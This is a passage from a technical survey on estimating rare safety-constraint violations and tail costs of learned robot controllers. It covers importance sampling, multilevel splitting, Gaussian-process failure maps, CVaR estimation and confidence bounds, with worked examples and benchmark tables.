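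The saving depends on knowing where the primitive fails. Suppose the known states account for only 40% of the violations and a second, unknown fault causes the rest. The engineer draws half the runs from the known states and half from the operating model. The second fault has a probability of 0.000006, so it appears in the 500 runs from the operating model in only about three of every thousand tests. In the other 997 tests, the estimate is about 0.000004, which is 60% too low, and it varies by only about 3% between tests. When the second fault does appear, the violating run has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 times the true value. The average over many tests is right, but almost every test gives a low estimate with a small apparent error.

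Drawing some runs from the operating model at least keeps the weights small. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show that if a share α of the runs comes from the risky region and the rest from the operating model, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This cap lets them prove an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − β:

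$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

V̂ is the variance of the weighted results. The researchers tested the bound on a braking problem much like the robot's. They first computed supposedly safe starting states for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². The gap between their bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for plain counting.

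For very rare violations, the last term of the bound dominates. In the example with two faults, α is one half, so with 95% confidence and 1,000 runs that term alone is 0.017. The bound allows for the unknown fault, but it is about 1,700 times the true probability. Reducing the last term to 0.00001 would take about 1.7 million runs, while plain counting needs only 300,000 clean runs for the same bound. A tight estimate from a few thousand runs relies on assuming that the proposal covers every important fault.

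### Fitting the proposal

The best proposal draws only violating runs, in the same proportions as in ordinary use. Every weight then equals *p*, so a single run gives the exact answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing *p*, but several methods approximate it.

The cross-entropy method, described earlier as a search, can also fit a proposal. It still fits each new distribution to the runs with the lowest margins, but weights each run by p/q, so likely violations count more than extreme ones. When the margin threshold reaches zero, it draws a final batch and applies the formula above. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that the estimates become less stable when the failures form separate clusters.

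Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed a failure of this kind in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They applied random torques to a pendulum that a controller was balancing and that could fall left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low but varied by only five percentage points over ten trials, so an engineer who repeated the test could have mistaken consistency for accuracy.

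Their own method lets the proposal depend on the state. A neural network observes the system at each time step and outputs a normal distribution from which the next disturbance comes, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans. It resembles the learned adversaries of the previous section, except that it acts at random with known probabilities, which makes reweighting possible. In the ratio of the two probabilities of a run, everything cancels except the disturbances:

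$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t|s_t)}{q(x_t|s_t)}$$

Here d(x|s) is the operating model's probability of disturbance *x* in state *s*. Because violations are rare at first, the network first learns from near misses. A smooth curve replaces the sharp cutoff between safe and violating runs, so a run that almost fails counts as a partial failure.

The table gives the average relative error of each estimate, with the spread over ten trials of 50,000 runs:

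| System | True probability | Plain counting | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0000196 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.0000590 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0000223 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.0000659 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

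The "true" values are estimates from ten million ordinary runs, so the pendulum's value has a standard error of about 7%. Any error in the state-dependent proposal's estimate for the pendulum is too small for this comparison to detect.

Long runs make the product of ratios unstable. If the proposal differs from the operating model by a factor of only 1.05 at each of 200 steps, always in the same direction, the importance weight is off by a factor of about 17,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this problem for language models, where a run is a series of randomly drawn tokens. Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered parameters. They train the copy to make the rare event more likely, while penalizing divergence at each step to keep it close to the original. The penalty works like a KL anchor, but it is there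 to keep the importance weights stable, and its strength rises when they become unstable.

For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over events. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to rank two similar primitives. The same idea could work for a primitive that chooses its actions at random, with an altered copy of the primitive as the proposal.

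### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones by lowering the margin threshold in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the operating model and compute their margins.
2. Set a threshold that the lowest tenth of the margins fall below, and discard the other runs.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again. Vary each copy at random, accepting only changes that stay below the threshold and that preserve the proportions of the operating model.
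4. Repeat with a lower threshold until the threshold reaches zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the underlying formula. For a margin ρ and thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0, with no threshold before the first, it is

$$\mathbb{P}(\rho<0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}(\rho<L_k \mid \rho<L_{k-1})$$

Five levels with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. With 1,000 runs per level, the relative variance of the estimate at each level is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the levels are independent, the five variances add up to 0.045, and the relative standard error is the square root, about 21%. Splitting achieves this with 5,000 runs, while plain counting would need about 2.2 million. Reducing the error to 10% takes 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in total, while plain counting would need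 ten million. In practice the errors are larger because copies of the same survivor resemble each other until they have changed many times.

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that runs should pass each level neither too rarely nor too often. If only one run in 1,000 passes a level, estimating that fraction is itself a rare-event problem. If 90% of runs pass each level, it takes about 109 stages to reach a probability of 0.00001.

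Splitting also needs a score that measures progress towards the rare event. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to pricing financial derivatives, lists this score among its main ingredients. The margin works well for the braking robot because it falls steadily as the robot starts closer to the obstacle. But another primitive might ignore a stop order if the planner has just cancelled and repeated it. A run in which the planner almost sends this sequence ends in a normal stop with a normal margin, so splitting does not favour it. The final estimate then omits the fault, and its calculated error can still be small.

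Parulekar and Liu used splitting to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. Importance sampling on the input text often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. Splitting works on the network's internal activations instead, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them. It was more accurate than the strongest competing method on two of three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Underestimates are usually the more dangerous error for a hard constraint, and when they counted for much more, the competing method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

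The number of inputs limits splitting too. *From Research to Practice*, a 2026 review of driving-system testing, reports that practitioners use similar techniques but name large scenario spaces as a key limitation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines staged thresholds with a mixture of proposal distributions. It reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 0.01 to 0.00001, and the method's advantage over two others grew as events became rarer and the number of dimensions increased.

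### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Splitting and the cross-entropy method both need a margin. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early alternative for pass-or-fail results. One agent in the paper controlled a simulated humanoid that had to remain standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so the agent's own failures were too few to train a network to recognize risky starting poses.

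Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records of earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen far more often, to predict the probability of failure f(x) from a start *x* and the stage of training. They drew starts from the operating model and accepted each with probability √f(x), which concentrates the tests on risky starts. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the outcome also depends on chance events that the tester cannot control. Dividing each failure by its acceptance probability, and multiplying the average by the overall acceptance rate, corrects for the bias toward risky starts.

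| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. Estimation counted as successful if 95% of attempts came within a factor of three of the true rate. The well-known 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions are for finding a single failure, which requires only one risky start. The reductions for estimating the rate were much smaller because this requires samples of every important kind of failure.

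The method assumes that the failures of earlier versions of the agent are related to those of the final one. The predictor can be wrong about how often the final agent fails, as long as it ranks the starts correctly. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

Anchored fine-tuning puts this assumption in doubt because it can create a fault that no earlier version had. The predictor might still help with the braking robot. Early versions of the primitive probably braked too softly at all speeds and hit obstacles whenever they had little room to stop. A predictor trained on them would mark the whole edge of the recoverable set as risky, including the wedge where the tuned primitive fails. But the predictor would not help with the primitive that ignores a repeated stop order if every earlier version obeyed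 such orders. It would assign a low risk to the states where that fault occurs, so the tests would sample them less often, or never if the predicted risk were exactly zero.

Versions saved during fine-tuning are a more relevant source of data, but they are not necessarily less reliable than the final one. If the fault develops gradually, the final version fails most often. An engineer could instead train extra versions with a weaker anchor, which might exaggerate the same fault, though this is also an assumption. Uesato and colleagues found that reliability did not improve steadily even in ordinary training. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 never failed under random testing. Counting failures could not distinguish between those 36, but the predictor helped select one that was more than three times as reliable as a random pick from them.

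Training records can also mislead because the policy in training is noisier than the one that will run on the robot and faces randomized conditions. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to copy recorded movements, raises this problem. It therefore tests the deployment version in a separate simulator every 125 training iterations and uses the failures to decide what to practise. Uesato and colleagues offer two precautions that are useful for a tuned primitive: using a predictor that assigns higher risk to unfamiliar starting states, and counting failures in ordinary random trials in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

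### Mapping the failing states with a statistical model

When each simulation is slow and there are only a few inputs, an engineer can instead build a map of where the system fails. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results, so that it predicts the probability of failure at every untested point. In each round they run three new tests:

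- one where the model is most uncertain, to find new failing regions
- one near the predicted boundary between safe and failing points, to locate it more precisely
- one inside a predicted failing region, chosen according to how likely each point is in use

The first two tests also start by favouring likely points, then gradually spread over the whole space. After the last round, the method adds up the operating probabilities of all points the model predicts will fail.

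Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulations, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. At that rate, random sampling would have produced about six failures. The estimate had settled after just over 400 simulations. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1%, compared with 5% to 26% when the same statistical model was trained on uniformly random points.

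The braking robot also has two main inputs, speed and distance, so the method would suit it well. The method is harder to extend to a humanoid. Moss and colleagues computed the final sum on a 500 by 500 grid, and the same resolution with twelve inputs would need about 2 × 10³² points. They suggest other sampling methods for larger problems. The sum also uses predicted rather than observed failures, so it misses any fault that lies between the tested points and that the model does not predict. Part-X showed this weakness in the falsification contest.

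### One planner and one environment

Every probability in this section holds only for the operating model used to calculate it. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on the distributions they chose for the angle and the distance. If a robot fails only on wet floors, and wet floors are three times as common as the engineer assumed, its violation rate is three times the estimate. The operating model also includes the planner, so joint fine-tuning changes the probability even when the primitive stays the same.

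An engineer can sometimes calculate the new probability from old runs. Suppose that the log contains each command *z* and that both planners choose their commands at random with known probabilities. The primitive and the environment are unchanged, so they cancel in the weight of a run, just as they did for disturbances:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_t|s_t)}$$

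For example, a log of 1.2 million runs contains 12 violations, a rate of 0.00001. Each violation followed a command to drive at 2 m/s near an obstacle, which the old planner gave with probability 0.001 and the new one gives with probability 0.01. If the planners otherwise behave alike, each violation has a weight of 0.01/0.001 = 10, and we can estimate the rate under the new planner as 0.0001 without running new simulations.

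Reweighting recorded runs works less well when the old and new planners differ at every decision. If both draw their commands from normal distributions with the same spread and means half a standard deviation apart, a single decision changes the weight only slightly. Over 50 such decisions, the weights become so uneven that a million recorded runs carry about as much information as four runs of the new planner. If the new planner always gives the same command in the same state, any recorded run in which the old planner chose differently gets a weight of zero.

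Reweighting cannot account for violations in states that the old planner never visited. If the old planner never ordered a stop from 2 m/s at 1.1 m, the log contains no collisions from that state, and the estimate could be zero even if the new planner causes a collision every day. The average weight of all the runs, safe and unsafe, gives a partial warning. It should be close to 1, but it will be about 0.7 if 30% of the new planner's runs are impossible under the old one. If only one run in 10,000 is impossible, the expected average is 0.9999, and sampling error would hide the difference. If the primitive failed in all those runs, they alone would produce ten times the old planner's violation rate.

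A more reliable approach is to measure the primitive and the planner separately. For runs that contain one stop each, the violation rate is

$$P_{\text{new}}=\sum_s h_{\text{new}}(s)\,v(s)$$

where h(s) is the probability that the planner orders the stop in a small region of states *s*, and v(s) is the probability that the primitive then violates the constraint. The engineer can measure v(s) by resetting the simulator to each region, including those that no planner has visited so far. These values remain valid for a new planner if it leaves the stop order in place and the floors stay the same, so only h(s) has to be measured again. If the new planner completes 300,000 runs without ordering a stop in any region where the primitive can fail, the 3/n rule bounds its violation rate at about one in 100,000.

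## Measuring the worst fraction of episodes

A violation rate counts a light touch against a wall the same as a full-speed crash. When the amount of harm matters, engineers give each episode a severity score, such as the impact speed or the number of time steps spent breaking a rule, and average the scores of the worst episodes.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Let *C* be the cost of an episode and α the share of episodes that counts as the tail, for example 0.1 for the worst tenth. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that no more than a share α of episodes exceed. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it in this way:

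$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{\eta:\ \mathbb{P}(C>\eta)\le\alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here F⁻¹(*u*) is the cost that a fraction *u* of episodes do not exceed. To estimate CVaR from *n* recorded episodes, the engineer averages the α*n* highest costs.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. The mean cost is 10, but the CVaR of the worst tenth is 100. The VaR is 0, because exactly a tenth of the episodes have a cost above 0. It would still be 0 if those episodes each had a cost of a million, so VaR does not measure how bad the tail is.

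Both measures come from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimize the CVaR of an investment portfolio and calculate its VaR at the same time. Their method uses an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

CVaR is never lower than VaR, so if the CVaR of the worst tenth of episodes is at most 25, no more than a tenth of episodes have a cost above 25.

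### Five algorithms with costly tails

Tetteh and Fleming measured how five standard safe-learning algorithms performed in their worst episodes on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the three navigation tasks they used, a robot drives to goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. Each violation adds 1 to the episode's cost for every step it lasts, and the limit is 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

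All five algorithms train the policy to keep its average cost within the budget. The three with "Lagrangian" in their names subtract a weighted cost penalty from the reward and raise the weight while the average cost is over budget. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes with new layouts.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth CVaR | CVaR divided by budget |
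|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
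| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

CPO is the only algorithm in the table that met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost of 139. Those episodes account for 13.9 of the 19, so the other 90% had a mean cost below 6. An engineer who looked only at the mean would have rejected the other algorithms' policies but passed CPO's.

### Tighter constraints in navigation and locomotion

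Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways to bring the tail within the budget:

- A network predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Where it cannot, the policy minimizes violations instead of maximizing reward.
- The policy observes how much of the episode's budget remains, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out.
- The weight of the cost penalty depends on the tail of recent training episodes instead of on their mean.
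- A network predicts the whole distribution of future costs for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty for the worst part of it.

None of them worked on the two navigation tasks where they were tried. On PointGoal1, stronger constraints pushed the return towards zero, while the CVaR stayed above about 130. This was no better than three of the standard algorithms, which had reached a CVaR of 110 to 134 with a return of about 25. On PointButton1, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

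The results were different in locomotion, where simulated robots run and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 597 on the HalfCheetah robot and 97 on the one-legged Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, penalizes the predicted tail cost and steers exploration towards promising actions. It reduced the CVaR to 0 on HalfCheetah and 1.0 on Hopper. HalfCheetah's return fell only from 3,255 to 2,868, and Hopper's from 1,164 to 877.

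This improvement did not require a tail-specific penalty. When OQ-SAC penalized the mean cost instead, the CVaR was 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper, and Hopper's return rose to 1,246. SAC-Lagrangian also reached a safe tail on both robots when its training budget was lowered to 10 or 5, though Tetteh and Fleming tested this with only one training run per setting.

Their explanation is that a policy's worst episodes can be controlled when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every HalfCheetah episode, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had returns near zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

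This explanation is close to a restatement of the result. A policy with a CVaR within the budget must keep at least 90% of its episodes within the budget, so if its return is also high, most of that return must come from safe episodes. It remains unclear why navigation policies rarely produce episodes that are both safe and high-return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in states the robot has to pass through to do its task. A running robot, by contrast, can probably stay just below its speed limit and still earn most of its reward.

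To examine this, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

CVaR rose with the number of hazards, except in the setting with two hazards. The policies for 4 and 16 hazards kept almost the same share of episodes within the budget, but CVaR was nearly five times as high with 16 hazards. With two hazards, only 6 episodes in 100 exceeded the budget, but their average cost must have been at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.2.

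The evidence is limited. Most results rest on three training runs, and each CVaR is the average of only ten episodes. The tail was controlled only in locomotion tasks, so some other difference between running and navigating could be the cause.

### Training with tail constraints

Some algorithms constrain the tail directly during training. For example, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a constraint that keeps the CVaR of the cost below a fixed limit. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main benchmark tables report the mean cost, so the tables do not show whether the method controlled the tail.

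Tangri and Calliess compared two CVaR-constrained algorithms, CPPO and CVaR-CPO, with their own method, Canary. The policies had to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit at or below 2%. Each cell below gives the average probability in the second half of training and, in brackets, the share of 30 training runs that met the 2% requirement.

| Task | CPPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
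| Walking robot with a limited battery | 4.8% (3%) | 3.8% (0%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| Navigation among hazards | 4.5% (47%) | 1.5% (87%) | 1.1% (87%) |
| Crossing an icy lake | 35.4% (0%) | 2.0% (53%) | 1.6% (87%) |

A CVaR below the limit would have guaranteed a violation probability of at most 2%, so training had not kept the CVaR below its limit in the runs that failed. One likely reason is that the CVaR estimates were noisy. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate from *N* episodes grows in proportion to 1/(αN) as the tail fraction α shrinks. With a 2% tail, only 20 episodes in a batch of 1,000 fall in the tail.

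Canary avoids estimating the tail. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost from the mean μ and standard deviation σ alone:

$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge\mu+\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}$$

Guaranteeing 2% with this bound requires the cost limit to be 7 standard deviations above the mean. This makes Canary cautious, and on the icy lake it earned a reward of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for CVaR-CPO. A guarantee of 0.01% would require about 100 standard deviations.

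The relative variance of Canary's estimates is proportional to 1/(fN), where *f* is the share of episodes with any cost. The estimates stay stable for small tails only if *f* is larger than the permitted violation probability, as when a robot uses battery power in every episode. If a primitive violates its constraint once in 10,000 episodes and otherwise has a cost of zero, most training batches contain no cost and so provide no training signal for either Canary or a CVaR constraint.

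Assuming a normal distribution makes the tail easier to estimate, but the estimate can be badly wrong. For the walking robot, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding it would be around one in a billion, about two million times lower than the rate Tangri and Calliess observed.

### Choosing which states to simulate

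When the engineer simulates complete episodes, nine tenths of them fall outside the worst tenth. If the simulator can start from any state, the engineer can instead choose where to collect data. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making this choice for a fixed policy.

Each query randomly samples a reward and a next state for a chosen state and action. Together, the samples give a model of the environment, which is used to calculate the distribution of returns and its CVaR. Higher returns are better, so CVaR here means the average return of the worst runs.

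More queries are useful where the outcome is uncertain and this uncertainty changes the CVaR. Let σ_g be the tail influence of state-action pair *g*, a measure of how much the CVaR estimate would vary with the outcome of one query there. With n_g queries for each pair, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

For a fixed total number of queries, the error is smallest when each pair's share is proportional to its influence:

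$$w_g=\frac{\sigma_g}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If two pairs have influences of 1 and 3, the first gets a quarter of the queries and the second gets three quarters, regardless of how often the policy visits them. Even a state the robot visits constantly needs few queries if its outcome is predictable or never affects the worst runs.

The influences are unknown in advance, so the method first spreads a small number of pilot queries evenly over all pairs. It uses the pilot to estimate the influences, then spreads a small share of the remaining queries evenly and allocates the rest by the formula. The final estimate uses only the queries made after the pilot.

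The pilot can miss a rare outcome. In one of Bourigault and colleagues' tests, ten state-action pairs each had a 1% chance of a bad result. The pilot took 40 queries from each pair, so it had a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of missing the bad result at any given pair. If a pair's pilot queries all look harmless, the method can assign it too small an influence and then too few further queries. In this test, the method's mean squared error was 5.4 times that of spreading the queries evenly.

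As a safeguard, Bourigault and colleagues average the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. Every pair then gets at least half of what either rule would give it, so the approximate squared error is at most twice that of the better rule. In the test above, averaging lowered the error from 5.4 to 2.0 times that of an even spread. When only one of the ten pairs affected the tail, the error was 0.37 times that of an even spread with averaging and 0.22 times with the influence-based shares alone.

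The safeguard does little to prevent testing from missing the braking robot's dangerous state. If the policy almost never visits a state and nothing bad happens there in the pilot, both rules give that state a small share of the queries. An engineer who suspects a fault in such states has to reserve queries for them.

The main benchmark was CliffWalking, a 4-by-12 grid where the agent walks along a cliff. The ground is slippery, so each step goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. The agent loses 100 points for a fall and 1 point for an ordinary step. Over 20 steps, the true CVaR of the worst tenth is −813 points, or about eight falls. The table gives the typical error of each estimate in points, calculated from the published mean squared errors over 500 repetitions. The budgets are averages over 149 state-action pairs and include the pilot.

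| How the queries are chosen | 50 queries per pair | 400 queries per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 130 | 46.6 |
| Complete episodes | 25.7 | 8.9 |
| By visits | 18.9 | 5.6 |
| By influence on the mean return | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| By tail influence, with the safeguard | 16.9 | 4.7 |
| By tail influence | 17.2 | 4.3 |

At the larger budget, tail influence lowered the mean squared error by 41% compared with visits and by 76% compared with complete episodes. At the smaller budget, it had no clear advantage over influence on the mean. The method requires a finite list of states, so a robot with continuous positions and speeds would first need a suitable grouping of its states.

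### Failures rarer than the tail

Falls are common in CliffWalking, whereas a primitive under test may fail once in thousands of episodes. Bourigault and colleagues proved that when the share of runs with any loss is smaller than α, CVaR is only a rescaled mean. The tail then contains all the bad runs, and perfect runs fill the rest of it. For a failure with a cost of 1 and a probability *p*, and a cost of 0 otherwise, the result is

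$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

If the failure has probability 0.0001, the CVaR of the worst tenth is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the braking robot collides at 0.43 m/s in one run out of 100,000, and the cost is the impact speed, the CVaR of the worst tenth is 0.000043 m/s, which looks like no collision.

Once the failure rate exceeds α, the CVaR stays at 1 even if failures become more common. In another test by Bourigault and colleagues, on the game FrozenLake, the policy failed 13.7% of the time, so every run in the worst tenth was a failure and small changes in the failure rate did not change the CVaR. For a pass-or-fail constraint, CVaR therefore contains no more information than the failure probability, and sometimes less.

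The engineer can choose a smaller tail. With α at 0.00001, the braking robot's CVaR is the full 0.43 m/s, but estimating it takes about as many runs as estimating the violation rate.

Any CVaR limit above zero also allows violations. A policy that breaks the rule for 25 steps in one episode out of ten would meet a worst-tenth limit of 25. If costs are never negative, a true CVaR of exactly zero means that violations have zero probability, but only with the planner and conditions used in the test. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence because it comes from a limited number of episodes. OQ-SAC had no costs in 100 HalfCheetah episodes per training run, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 3% for each policy.

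Using the constraint margin as the cost also lets safe runs cancel out a violation in the average. If nine of the ten worst stops end 10 cm short of the obstacle and one overshoots by 4.6 cm, the average margin is still 8.5 cm. Setting the cost to zero for every safe run and to the size of the overshoot for the others prevents this.

### Graded harm and comparisons between versions

CVaR is useful when harm varies in severity and most runs cause some, as with the force of a gripper on fragile objects or the strain on a knee motor. It can also distinguish primitives with the same violation rate. Suppose two versions of the braking primitive each collide in 1% of stops, one at 0.43 m/s and the other at 2 m/s. With α at 0.01, their CVaRs are 0.43 and 2 m/s.

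The same property can mislead an engineer working with a hard constraint. If the first version collided in 4% of stops instead, its worst-tenth CVaR would be 0.17 m/s, compared with 0.2 m/s for the second. The first version would rank as safer despite breaking the constraint four times as often. A report on tail cost should therefore also give the number of violations.

Comparisons of CVaR should also be paired. Tetteh and Fleming reset the simulator with the same series of seeds for every policy, so no policy looked worse only because it got harder layouts.

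### Confidence intervals for CVaR

The uncertainty of a CVaR estimate depends mainly on the number of episodes in the tail. For bounded costs, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives an error bound in which αn, the expected number of tail episodes, replaces the usual sample size *n*. Estimating the average cost of the worst tenth from 100 episodes is therefore about as uncertain as estimating an ordinary average from ten.

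Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived confidence bounds that need no assumption about the shape of the distribution and are usually tighter than earlier ones. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrote them in a simpler form. If no episode can cost more than *b*, then with probability of at least 1 − δ

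$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\right)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\epsilon}+\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\,b,\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound assumes that a share ε of episodes might have the maximum cost, *b*, without appearing in the sample. If ε is at least α, the bound is *b*. With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.122, which is larger than the worst tenth's α of 0.1. For the locomotion tasks, where an episode's cost can reach 1,000, the upper bound on the worst-tenth CVaR is therefore 1,000 whatever the sample contains.

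Even 10,000 episodes without any cost would give an upper bound of 122, nearly five times the budget of 25. When no episode incurs a cost, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound. It bounds the probability that an episode incurs any cost at 3/n, so the CVaR is at most 3b/(αn), and 1,200 cost-free episodes are enough to lower that bound to 25.

Bootstrapping, which resamples the recorded episodes, gives narrower intervals, but they can be too narrow. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018), which uses another name for CVaR, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time and that CVaR needed larger samples than VaR. If the sample contains no violations, no resample will either, and both ends of the interval will be zero.

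Fitting a curve to the largest costs can extend the estimate to smaller fractions of episodes. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) tested this for the worst 0.2% of outcomes. Most of its 95% intervals were about as reliable as intended, but for one heavy-tailed distribution only 73% contained the true value, even with 50,000 samples. A fitted curve also cannot predict a separate fault that caused none of the recorded costs.

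An interval should describe the specific network that will run on the robot, because an average over several training runs describes the training method and can hide one bad policy. OQ-SAC's average CVaR on the Walker2d robot was 10.7, well within the budget, but one of the five policies had a CVaR of 28.3.

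## Proving that no state in a region violates the constraint

Even a very large number of random tests can miss a violation. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) simulated a drone flying past an obstacle a million times and found only seven collisions. At that rate, 100,000 runs would have had about an even chance of finding none. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) ran 10,000 simulations from each point on a grid of states for a rover that misjudges its own position. The results settled after a tenth of the runs, yet they missed many states from which some sequence of errors leads to a collision.

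A certificate is a proof that the constraint holds for every state in a stated region, under a stated model. It covers the states in that region that the trials did not test, and every sequence of disturbances within the stated limits.

### Bounding a network's output over a box of states

Most proofs about neural networks rely on bound propagation. The engineer chooses a box of states, such as all states with a speed from 1.9 to 2.0 m/s and a distance from 1.15 to 1.20 m. A program then calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the box.

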